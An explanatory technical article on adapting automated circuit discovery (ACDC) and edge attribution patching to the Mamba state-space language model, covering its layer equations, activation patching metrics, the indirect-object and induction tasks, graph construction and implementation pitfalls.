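# Automated circuit discovery and edge attribution patching in Mamba

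## Mamba, circuits and the two test tasks

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a trained neural network that carry out a particular task. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) tests connections one at a time, while edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all of them at once. Researchers built both methods on transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. Mamba is a recurrent language model with no attention heads, so the methods need rebuilding before they can run on it. The first studies to do this date from 2024 and used models with 130 to 370 million parameters.

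### Circuits and the residual stream

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a given task. Finding one requires representing the model's computation as a graph of nodes (layers, attention heads, embeddings) joined by edges, so that a circuit is a subgraph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, both use the term in this sense. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, and a graph of whole layers will give a different circuit for the same behaviour from a graph of single attention heads.

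Circuit discovery comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to reconstructing source code from a compiled binary. Their motive is safety, because developers and users keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in models trained years earlier, and understanding the internal computation might let people anticipate such problems. Nobody can yet explain that computation for a large model on all inputs, so circuit researchers study narrow tasks with one clearly correct next word.

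What makes the graph tractable is the residual stream, the running sum, at each token position, to which the embedding and every layer add their outputs. (A token is a word or word fragment, the unit the model processes.) Write $r_t^{(j)}$ for the stream at position $t$ just before layer $j$, $e_t$ for the embedding and $o_t^{(i)}$ for the output of layer $i$. Then

$$r_t^{(j)} = e_t + \sum_{i<j} o_t^{(i)}.$$

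Because this is a sum, a researcher can replace one layer's term in the input of one later layer with a different vector and leave everything else unchanged. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of a transformer's attention head as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

### Why Mamba is a test case

Gu and Dao (2023) designed Mamba to avoid attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text length during training and which requires the model to store the whole context while generating. Mamba instead compresses the context into a fixed-size memory, with little loss of quality at small scale. In their comparison, the 370-million-parameter Mamba averaged 50.0% on standard language benchmarks, against 48.2% for Pythia-410M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data.

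Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied Mamba to find out whether interpretability tools would still work if models like it replaced transformers. Some techniques had already transferred, including fact editing, linear probes and steering by adding vectors to activations. These techniques act on activations wherever they occur, so they depend little on the architecture. Circuit methods depend on it much more, because the parts of a typical transformer circuit are attention heads. Mamba keeps the additive residual stream but has no attention heads, which makes it a fairly clean test of how much circuit methods depend on each.

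Mamba remains an unusual subject for circuit discovery. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on four pretrained language models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small), all of which are transformers.

### One Mamba layer, step by step

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso study mamba-370m, and Danielle and Paulo published a walk-through of this model with code. The model has 48 identical layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. Each layer performs the following steps.

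1. *Input projection.* The layer normalizes the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by two learned matrices, which yields two vectors of 2,048 numbers. One goes on to the convolution. The other, the skip branch, stays unused until the gating step.
2. *Short convolution.* Each of the 2,048 channels has its own filter of four weights, which combines the channel's value at the current token with its values at the three tokens before. A convolution slice is the part of this filter that reads one relative position, such as the previous token. In mamba-370m the slice for three tokens back is always zero, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso put down to a probable bug in the training code, so the filter in fact reaches back two tokens.
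3. *SiLU.* A fixed nonlinearity, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, acts on each number separately.
4. *SSM.* The state space model updates the layer's memory and reads from it.
5. *Gating.* The layer applies SiLU to the skip branch and multiplies the SSM's output by the result, number by number.
6. *Output projection.* A learned matrix maps the 2,048 numbers back to 1,024.
7. *Addition.* The layer adds this vector to the residual stream. The vector added at one token position is the layer's per-layer contribution there.

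A transformer alternates attention layers with MLPs, feed-forward blocks that process each token separately. Mamba has neither, and Gu and Dao use two Mamba layers to match the parameter count of one attention layer and one MLP.

The SSM is the part that needs equations. Take a single channel, so that its input $x_t$ at token $t$ is one number. The layer keeps for this channel a hidden state $h_t$ of 16 numbers, its memory from token to token, and computes

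$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

The first equation combines a fraction of the old state with a contribution from the current input. $\bar{A}_t$ is diagonal, so it scales each of the state's 16 numbers separately. The second equation computes the output from the state and adds the current input multiplied by a learned weight, $D$. All 2,048 channels run this recurrence in parallel, so each layer's hidden state has 32,768 numbers regardless of prompt length.

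In earlier state space models $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ were constants. Such a model treats every token alike and has no way to store a name and ignore a comma. Gu and Dao's change was to compute these quantities from the current input. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the full vector of 2,048 channel values that enters the SSM at token $t$. Then, for one channel,

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w_\Delta \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + b_\Delta), \quad \bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \quad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t W_B \mathbf{x}_t, \quad C_t = W_C \mathbf{x}_t,$$

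where $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ is always positive, $W_B$ and $W_C$ are learned projections shared by all channels, and $w_\Delta$, $b_\Delta$ and $A$ belong to the channel. The model stores $A$ as $-\exp(A_{\log})$, which is always negative, so every entry of $\bar{A}_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the state cannot blow up as the text gets longer. (Gu and Dao's general formula for $\bar{B}$ is more complicated. Danielle and Paulo show that it reduces to $\Delta_t B_t$, with $B_t = W_B \mathbf{x}_t$, when $\Delta_t A$ is small, and the implementation uses the short form throughout.)

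The step size $\Delta_t$ therefore controls keeping and writing together. With $A=-1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%, of the old state and writes the current token with a factor of 0.1. A step size of 3 keeps about 5% and writes with a factor of 3. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case (one state number, $A=-1$, $B=1$, their general formula for $\bar{B}$) the recurrence becomes

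$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + b),$$

which is the gate of older recurrent networks.

Substituting the recurrence into itself shows how an early token affects a later one. The part of $y_t$ that comes from token $s$ by way of the hidden state is

$$C_t\,(\bar{A}_t \bar{A}_{t-1} \cdots \bar{A}_{s+1})\,\bar{B}_s x_s.$$

To carry information from $s$ to $t$, a Mamba layer has to write it at $s$, preserve it at every token in between, and read it at $t$. A single intervening token with a large step size can erase the channel's state. By contrast, an attention head at $t$ can read from $s$ directly.

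A Mamba layer mixes tokens in two places, the short convolution and the SSM, and every other step treats each position on its own. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call any movement of information from one position to a later one token cross-talk. In a transformer, all of it happens in attention. In Mamba, the convolution spans a few tokens and the hidden state spans the whole text. The convolution comes first, so the SSM's input at position $t$ can carry information about the token at $t-1$ as well as the token at $t$, and replacing the convolution's input also changes the SSM's input. Mamba-2, the successor architecture, keeps this order. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes its layer as a local memory, then a linear state update with an input-dependent decay between 0 and 1, then gating and projection.

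### Patching and how to score it

To learn which components a task depends on, researchers change an activation (any number or vector the network computes on the way to its output) and see how the answer changes. A crude method, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average value as a constant offset, so they replaced activations with their averages instead.

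Activation patching is more selective. It overwrites an activation in one run of the model with the same activation from a run on a different prompt. The two prompts form a matched pair: a clean prompt, and a corrupted prompt altered so that the correct answer changes. Take

*Then, Nora, Felix and Ruth went to the museum. Ruth and Nora gave a ring to*

where the answer is Felix. Changing the second "Nora" to "Felix" gives a corrupted prompt of the same form whose answer is Nora. Nearly everything else (the grammar, the museum, the fact that a name must come next) is the same in both, so a patch between them picks out the components that track who is missing from the second sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method only ever traces the difference between the two prompts. A component that merely signals "a name comes next"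 may be vital to the task and still show no effect at all.

Patching can go in either direction. Resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in the clean run with the same activation from the corrupted run. If this breaks the answer, the model needed that activation. The opposite direction puts clean activations into a corrupted run and checks which ones restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that the two directions can disagree. If the answer requires both activations A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, so resample ablation misses both.

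Resample ablation has an advantage over zeroing because it inserts a value that the model actually produces on an ordinary prompt. In a recurrent model, however, the altered value can also pass through the hidden state to every later token.

The usual score starts from logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next token. Let $LD$ be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. The normalized logit difference is

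$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|\,LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}.$$

Suppose the model's logit for Felix is 3 higher than its logit for Nora on the clean prompt, so $LD_{\text{clean}} = 3$, and 2 lower on the corrupted prompt, so $LD_{\text{corrupted}} = -2$. Resample ablation of some layer lowers the clean run's logit difference to $LD_{\text{patched}} = 1$, which gives a score of $(1+2)/5 = 0.6$. A score of 1 means the patched logit difference matches the clean one, and 0 means it matches the corrupted one, so this ablation has removed 40% of the gap. Under resample ablation, a *low* score therefore marks an important component. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso often plot one minus the score so that important components stand out. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a patch that raised the logit difference to 4 would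 score 1.2.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso added the absolute value in the denominator to handle prompts that the model gets wrong. If the model favours Nora on the clean prompt ($LD_{\text{clean}}=-1$) and slightly favours Felix on the corrupted one ($LD_{\text{corrupted}}=0.5$), the denominator without the absolute value is negative, and a search that maximizes the score would favour edits that make the model more wrong. The absolute value fixes this, with the minor drawback that the untouched clean run scores −1 on such a prompt. A score of 1 therefore means "behaves as on the clean prompt" only where the model already prefers the right name.

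Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain why they prefer to score by logit difference and corrupt prompts by swapping names. Scoring by the probability of the right answer can miss components that push against that answer, which the logit difference catches. Swapping one name for another also keeps the prompt ordinary. An older method added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, and Zhang and Nanda found evidence that this disrupts the model's internal mechanisms. Under noise, one attention head that helps GPT-2 small with indirect-object identification even appeared to hurt it.

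### Indirect-object identification

The prompt about Nora, Felix and Ruth is an example of the first test task, indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model must predict the name that has not been repeated. Wang and colleagues introduced the task with two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and traced how GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts "Mary". Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its main path is easiest to follow backwards from the output, which is also how they found it.

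Three *name-mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in the notation layer.head) produce the answer. At the last token they attend to the earlier names, most strongly to the unrepeated one, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to into the output. Four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), named for the repeated subject (S), "John", cause them to pick the right name. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, so that the name movers attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues patched this path, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on heads in earlier layers that detect the repetition, some by attending directly from the second "John" to the first, others through induction. The remaining classes are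 negative name movers, which lower the answer's score, and backup name movers.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. The full model puts "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 logits on average, and the circuit alone reaches 87% of that. Ablation can understate a head's importance, though. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. Patching single heads can also miss important ones. Zhang and Nanda, using name swaps and the logit difference, detected only one of the three name movers this way. They concluded that finding a complete circuit also requires path patching, a resample ablation whose effect is restricted to chosen paths.

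Later work has not overturned the account of the head classes. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs. The same kinds of heads grew stronger and some new ones joined them, but no new mechanism appeared. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test bed, auditing when GPT-2 small gets it wrong. Reported accuracy on the task varies, so the figures need some care. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, Mueller and colleagues report 92% when the model has to generate the answer, and the 2026 audit reports 79.7%.

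For Mamba, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used prompts with three names because they found that two-name prompts made the task too easy and the results misleading. They chose mamba-370m, the smallest Mamba that does well, with about 96% accuracy on their templates. They corrupted prompts in five ways. Three corruptions, one for each position the unrepeated name can occupy in the first sentence, replace that name with a new one. The other two change which names recur in the second sentence by altering its first or second name. Patching can then show separately where the model handles the answer and where it handles the repetition that rules out the other names.

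### Induction

In the second, simpler task, the model should predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, once a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", "Potter" is likely after the next "Harry". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for this on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that the model can't rely on memorized phrases.

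Transformers complete the pattern A B … A with B by using two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the position of B also records that A came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position with that record and copies B to the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer of attention is not enough because B and the second A have nothing in common at the start, so the first layer has to create the link. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer ones.

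The two tasks overlap because GPT-2 small's IOI circuit uses induction heads. Previous-token heads mark the token after the first "John", and induction heads at the second "John" detect that mark. Their output points to the earlier position of "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass it on. Token-level copying is only part of how large transformers repeat text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

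Mamba can perform induction too. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on the task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it answered perfectly on sequences of over a million, while none of the other architectures they tried stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. They credit the selective SSM, which can store the relevant token and ignore everything in between. That explains how the model retains B until the second A arrives, but not how the layer links B to the A before it, which the previous-token head does in a transformer. The short convolution is the obvious candidate, since it passes the previous token to the SSM within the same layer.

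## A circuit graph without attention edges, and how ACDC searches it

Researchers have to design a graph before an automated search can run on it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers pick a task with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then run patching experiments until they have removed every connection that isn't needed for the task. ACDC automates only the patching experiments. Researchers still decide how to divide the model, and most of the work of adapting ACDC to Mamba is in that step.

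### The graph for a transformer

In a transformer, the nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the output. Each head computes a query from the residual stream at its own token, and a key and a value from the stream at every token up to and including that one. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a token, and the value is what it copies from that token.

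Conmy and colleagues therefore give every head separate query, key and value inputs. This lets an edge from an earlier head affect a later head's query without changing its key or value. Describing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small requires this distinction because the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when divided this way. Only 91 of them don't touch an attention head, and these connect the embedding, the 12 MLPs and the output to one another. Mamba has no attention heads, so nearly all of GPT-2 small's edges have no counterpart in it.

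Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave each Mamba layer whole, without the three-way split into query, key and value used for transformers. An SSM also has a quantity for writing ($\bar{B}_t$) and one for reading ($C_t$), but these are harder to patch separately. In a transformer, query, key and value each have their own projection directly from the residual stream, whereas a Mamba layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from a single vector that has already passed through the input projection, the short convolution and SiLU. To send one earlier layer's corrupted output into $C_t$ alone, a researcher would have to run the front half of the layer a second time.

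### The graph for Mamba

Their graph for mamba-370m has 50 nodes: the embedding, the 48 layers, and the output, which is the residual stream after the last layer has added its contribution. Every node has an edge to every later node, because each layer's input is the sum of everything added before it. That gives

- 48 edges from the embedding to a layer,
- 1,128 from a layer to a later layer ($48 \times 47 / 2$),
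- 48 from a layer to the output,
- 1 from the embedding straight to the output,

or 1,225 in total, about a twenty-seventh of the number in GPT-2 small.

The graph is smaller but less detailed. A GPT-2 small circuit can include one head of a layer and leave out the other eleven, whereas a Mamba circuit at this level includes or excludes all 2,048 channels of a layer together. If a layer does two unrelated jobs for the same task, both end up in one node.

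### Patching one edge

Patching the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$ means changing what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$ and nothing else. Keep the earlier notation for the residual stream, and mark values from the corrupted run with a prime. A researcher can take one term out of the sum and put in its corrupted version:

$$\tilde{r}_t^{(j)} = r_t^{(j)} - o_t^{(i)} + {o'}_t^{(i)}.$$

The patched input of layer $j$ is its input minus layer $i$'s output plus layer $i$'s corrupted output. For an edge from the embedding, $e_t$ and $e'_t$ take the place of the two outputs. In the basic graph, an edge covers the whole prompt, so the replacement happens at every token position at once.

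As an example, let the stream be a single number. The embedding is 1, layer 0 adds 2 and layer 1 adds 4, so layer 2 receives 7. In the corrupted run, layer 0 adds 5. Patching the edge from layer 0 to layer 2 gives layer 2 an input of $7 - 2 + 5 = 10$. Layer 1 still receives 3 and still adds 4.

The subtracted $o_t^{(i)}$ has to come from the current forward pass. Midway through a search, layer $i$ may be running on a patched input, so its output differs from its clean-prompt output. Subtracting a stored clean value would leave that difference in the residual stream.

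When a researcher patches several edges into the same layer, the corrections add up. Patching *all* the edges into layer $j$ replaces every term of its input sum, so the layer receives the same input as in the corrupted run and produces the same output. Patching an edge that leaves the layer then has no effect, because it replaces a corrupted vector with an identical one.

#### Why the input has to be a copy

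This formula is easy to implement incorrectly because a Mamba layer computes its output from the residual stream and then adds that output back to the stream. Code that overwrites the stream itself changes both the layer's input and the stream to which the output is added.

Suppose layer 2 in the example outputs 6 when its input is 10. The stream after layer 2 should be $7 + 6 = 13$. If the patch overwrites the stream, the result is $10 + 6 = 16$. The extra 3 is the difference between layer 0's corrupted and clean outputs, and every later layer and the output would receive it too. The experiment would have patched the edges from layer 0 to all of those nodes, while the researcher believed it had patched only one edge.

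Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, the code library for these experiments, handles this by providing two places to intervene at the start of each layer. One is the residual stream itself. The other is a copy that goes only into that layer's computation, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patch edges there. The library makes the copy only when an experiment asks for it, because copying uses a lot of resources.

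The copy is also taken before the layer normalizes its input. Normalization divides the vector by its root mean square, so the effect of swapping one contribution depends on how large the others are. The convolution, SSM and gating that follow aren't additive either. So although the formula replaces a term of the sum exactly, the effects of patching two edges separately may not add up to the effect of patching both together.

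### The ACDC search

ACDC uses this patch over and over, working from the output back towards the embedding.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
2. Begin with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Choose one edge into the current node. Run the model on the clean prompts with that edge patched, along with every edge the search has already deleted.
4. Measure how much worse the result is than it was before this edge was patched. If the change is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
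5. After testing every edge into the node, move to the node before it and repeat.

Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the graph that remains at some point in the search, and let $H_{\text{new}}$ be $H$ without the edge under test. Conmy and colleagues delete the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the next-token probability distributions of the full model and the reduced graph differ, averaged over the prompts. It is zero when they agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still describes ACDC in terms of KL divergence, with the logit difference as the usual alternative.

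The following run uses invented numbers on a two-layer model with six edges. The score is the normalized logit difference, and the search deletes an edge if patching it lowers the score by less than 0.05.

| Edge tested | Score before | Score with edge patched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 → output | 1.00 | 0.35 | keep |
| layer 0 → output | 1.00 | 0.98 | delete |
| embedding → output | 0.98 | 0.97 | delete |
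| layer 0 → layer 1 | 0.97 | 0.30 | keep |
| embedding → layer 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | delete |
| embedding → layer 0 | 0.94 | 0.00 | keep |

The remaining edges form a chain from the embedding through layer 0 and layer 1 to the output. The chain scores 0.94, a loss of 0.06, although no single deletion lowered the score by more than 0.03. The threshold limits the loss at each step, but the losses can add up.

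Working backwards lets the search remove irrelevant parts of the model automatically. If a layer has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so patching its incoming edges doesn't change the score and the search deletes them too.

#### How many forward passes it takes

ACDC needs one forward pass for each edge, and each pass runs the model on the whole batch of prompts. The complete Mamba graph therefore takes 1,225 passes, plus the initial clean and corrupted runs. The number of passes grows quadratically with the number of nodes, because a graph with an edge between every pair of $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ edges. A Mamba with 96 layers would need 4,753 passes, roughly four times as many as one with 48. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the growth as exponential, but that can't be right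 for the algorithm above.

ACDC's running time on a transformer varies a lot with the settings. Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI in GPT-2 small in eight minutes, using 50 prompts and an A100 GPU, without splitting the heads into queries, keys and values. Some of their larger runs, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours.

Running a forward pass for each of the 1,225 edges is manageable for a model the size of mamba-370m. If the search counts an edge separately at each token position, however, a 20-token IOI prompt would have 24,500 edges and need a forward pass for each, which is a good reason to estimate their effects from gradients instead.

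#### Where the search goes wrong

On transformers, Conmy and colleagues could compare ACDC's output with circuits already found by hand. For a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the manual circuit. On IOI, the run they present recovered nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. This part of the circuit is enough for the task, but the 2026 review overstates the result by crediting ACDC with rediscovering the complete IOI circuit.

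Some of the missing heads work against the right answer. Deleting such a head's edges improves the logit difference, so a search designed to keep the logit difference high will always delete them. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative name movers with this metric at any threshold. They did recover them with KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds, where the search also kept many heads that the manual analysis had not identified.

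The metric made a large difference. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it separated edges in the manual circuit from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. This is a concern for Mamba, since Ensign and Garriga-Alonso measured edges by their effect on the normalized logit difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the Mamba study corrupts prompts by changing a single name, while Conmy and colleagues used unrelated names throughout. Their manual circuit is also an imperfect reference, because they built its 1,041 edges by connecting whole groups of heads. Still, the same check can't be run on Mamba, because nobody has a manual circuit for it.

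Redundancy causes a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests one head and deletes it because the other still produces the output. The remaining head is now necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit appears to have one essential head, but only the order of testing determines which one. Order also affected their results on a real task, induction in a small two-layer transformer. ACDC could make the same mistake in Mamba when two layers supply the same information to a later one.

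### A finer graph inside each layer

After a search has established that a layer matters, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use a second graph to find which part of the layer matters. This graph keeps the edges between layers and adds edges within each layer for each convolution slice, the SSM and the skip branch.

The convolution divides neatly because it is another sum. For one channel of mamba-370m, with $x_t$ now standing for the value that enters the convolution, its output is

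$$c_t = b + w_0 x_t + w_{-1} x_{t-1} + w_{-2} x_{t-2},$$

where $b$ is a constant and the weight for three tokens back is zero and drops out. Patching the slice for the previous token works just like patching an edge between layers:

$$\tilde{c}_t = c_t - w_{-1} x_{t-1} + w_{-1} x'_{t-1}.$$

This separates a layer that uses the current token from one that uses the token before it.

Replacing the SSM's input changes the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$, as well as what the layer writes to its hidden state. Patching the skip branch changes how much of each channel gets through the gating step at a given token. The finer graph adds at most five edges per layer (three for the working slices, one for the SSM and one for the skip branch), or $48 \times 5 = 240$ in total.

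The library's faster implementation of the convolution can't be used here, because it performs the convolution and SiLU in a single operation, which leaves no separate convolution output to patch. The layer-level graph can still use the faster implementation, since that graph needs only the layers' inputs and outputs.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso narrowed the graph with EAP before running ACDC. They ranked the edges between layers by EAP's gradient-based estimate of their importance and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that still gave at least 85% accuracy. They then ran ACDC on the surviving edges and the new within-layer ones, with a threshold of 0.0001. Syed and colleagues had recommended this order after testing it on a small transformer that completes Python documentation, where the combination matched the circuit found by hand better than EAP alone did.

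ACDC can only delete edges, so it never tests an edge that EAP has underestimated and discarded, which is a weakness of this arrangement. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treat the second pass as a source of hints about what each layer uses, and would prefer a version of EAP that covers the inside of the layer and makes ACDC unnecessary.

A threshold of 0.0001 is very low. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 5 apart, it corresponds to a change of 0.0005 logits. Even if ACDC deleted all 1,225 layer-level edges and each deletion lowered the metric by just under the threshold, the metric would fall by less than 0.13 in total. ACDC will therefore keep any edge that helps the task even slightly, and as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out, most of the edges deleted in this pass hinder the task. The resulting graph will include edges of little importance and lack most of those that hinder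 the task.

### Movement between tokens

Both graphs lack edges between different token positions, which a transformer graph can include. The patching formula replaces layer $i$'s contribution at token $t$ in layer $j$'s input at the same token $t$, so information moves between tokens only inside a node.

A transformer graph with separate nodes for each token position can represent that movement directly, because a head's output at one token has edges from its keys and values at earlier tokens. Conmy and colleagues describe such a graph for the prompt "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 small should complete with "she". In ACDC's circuit, heads 4.3 and 6.0 carry information from "Sarah" to "is", and two later heads use it to produce the pronoun.

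If a Mamba layer did the same job, a positional version of the graph would have one edge entering the layer at "Sarah" and another leaving it at "is", with nothing connecting them. With only one edge on each side, the connection is easy to guess. But if edges enter at two names and leave at two later tokens, there are four possible routes through the layer, and the graph doesn't show which of them the layer uses.

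Some of the missing information can be inferred. A clean prompt and its corrupted partner differ only at certain names, so their embeddings are identical at every other token. An edge at one of those other tokens can matter only if an earlier layer has moved the difference there. The convolution slices in the finer graph add a little more detail, since an edge for the slice at −1 means that information came from the previous token. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso count each slice once for the whole prompt, so the edge doesn't identify which token that was. The hidden state, which can carry a name across the entire prompt, has only one SSM edge per layer.

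A researcher could in principle add edges between tokens. The recurrence gives an explicit term for what token $s$ contributes to the SSM's output at token $t$ through the hidden state, and that term could be replaced alone. This intervention would be somewhat artificial, because the input at $s$ also determines the step size $\Delta_s$, and therefore how much of the state from before $s$ survives. A real change to token $s$ would also alter the contributions of earlier tokens, which this edge would hold fixed. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's graph has no such edges, and they study movement between tokens by ablating the convolution and the hidden state separately.

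## Edge attribution patching by layer and token position

EAP needs only a handful of passes for the whole graph, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in a layer's input, so a single backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of patching any edge. Nanda introduced this approximation in *Attribution Patching* (2023) because activation patching becomes impractical for testing very small parts of a model or for working with large models. Syed and colleagues used it to find circuits by scoring every edge and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

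### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Patching the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$ adds the following vector to layer $j$'s input at token $t$:

$$\delta_t^{(i)} = {o'}_t^{(i)} - o_t^{(i)}.$$

This is the change in layer $i$'s contribution, corrupted minus clean. As *How To Do Patching Fast* points out, the input at the end of an edge changes by exactly as much as the output at its start. Let $M$ be the metric and $g_t^{(j)}$ its gradient with respect to layer $j$'s input, meaning the separate copy of the residual stream that only layer $j$ reads. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

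$$M_{\text{patched}} - M \approx \sum_t \delta_t^{(i)} \cdot g_t^{(j)}.$$

In the earlier one-number example, layer 0's contribution rises from 2 to 5, which raises layer 2's input from 7 to 10. If the metric falls by 0.1 for each unit added to that input, the estimated effect is $3 \times (-0.1) = -0.3$. If the embedding rises from 1 to 3 in the corrupted run, the edge from the embedding to layer 2 scores $2 \times (-0.1) = -0.2$, using the same gradient. Syed and colleagues show that all edges that add into a common input can share a gradient, because the gradient depends only on where the edge ends.

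For mamba-370m, the calculation needs 49 sets of differences (the embedding and 48 layers) and 49 sets of gradients (48 layers and the output). Multiplying each difference by the gradient at every later node gives all 1,225 edge scores. The basic method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

A negative score means that corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge helps the task. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, which also keeps edges that strongly hinder the task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edges from the name movers mostly have negative scores, and edges from the negative name movers mostly have positive ones. ACDC discards the edges from the negative name movers when it uses the logit difference as its metric. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write only that they sort edges by attribution. Their later ACDC pass deleted mostly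 edges that hinder the task, so EAP must have kept many such edges, which suggests that they also ranked by absolute value.

EAP can't use KL divergence from the full model as its metric. The divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can't go below zero, so the unpatched run is a minimum where the gradient is zero, and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference, even though KL divergence had worked better for ACDC on IOI.

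Normalizing the logit difference divides it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which also divides the gradient by that gap. If two prompts have equal raw gradients, one with a gap of 0.5 logits counts ten times as much in the average as one with a gap of 5.

### Where to take the gradient

Syed and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run, with no edge patched. The documentation page *edge attribution patching*, which covers a replication of their code, describes the same calculation using a mask value for each edge. A value of 0 leaves the edge unchanged, and a value of 1 patches it completely. The EAP score is the derivative of the metric with respect to the mask value, evaluated at 0.

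Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do something different for Mamba:

1. They attach a backward hook, a piece of code that records the gradient, to the input of every layer.
2. They run a forward pass with every edge patched.
3. They compute the metric on the resulting logits and propagate its gradient backwards.

Because every edge is patched, the forward pass in step 2 has the same values as an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. Nanda's original method also takes the gradient on the corrupted run, to estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation. Up to sign, the Mamba score likewise estimates how much it would help to restore one contribution while everything else stays corrupted.

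This is easy to get wrong in code. In the fully patched pass, every layer outputs its corrupted vector, so the clean outputs needed for $\delta$ must come from a separate run. The backward pass must also treat the patch as a constant. Layer $i$'s current output enters layer $j$'s input once through the residual stream and once, with a minus sign, through the patch. If the software differentiates both terms, their gradients cancel, and no gradient gets past the output node. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't mention this cancellation in their three steps.

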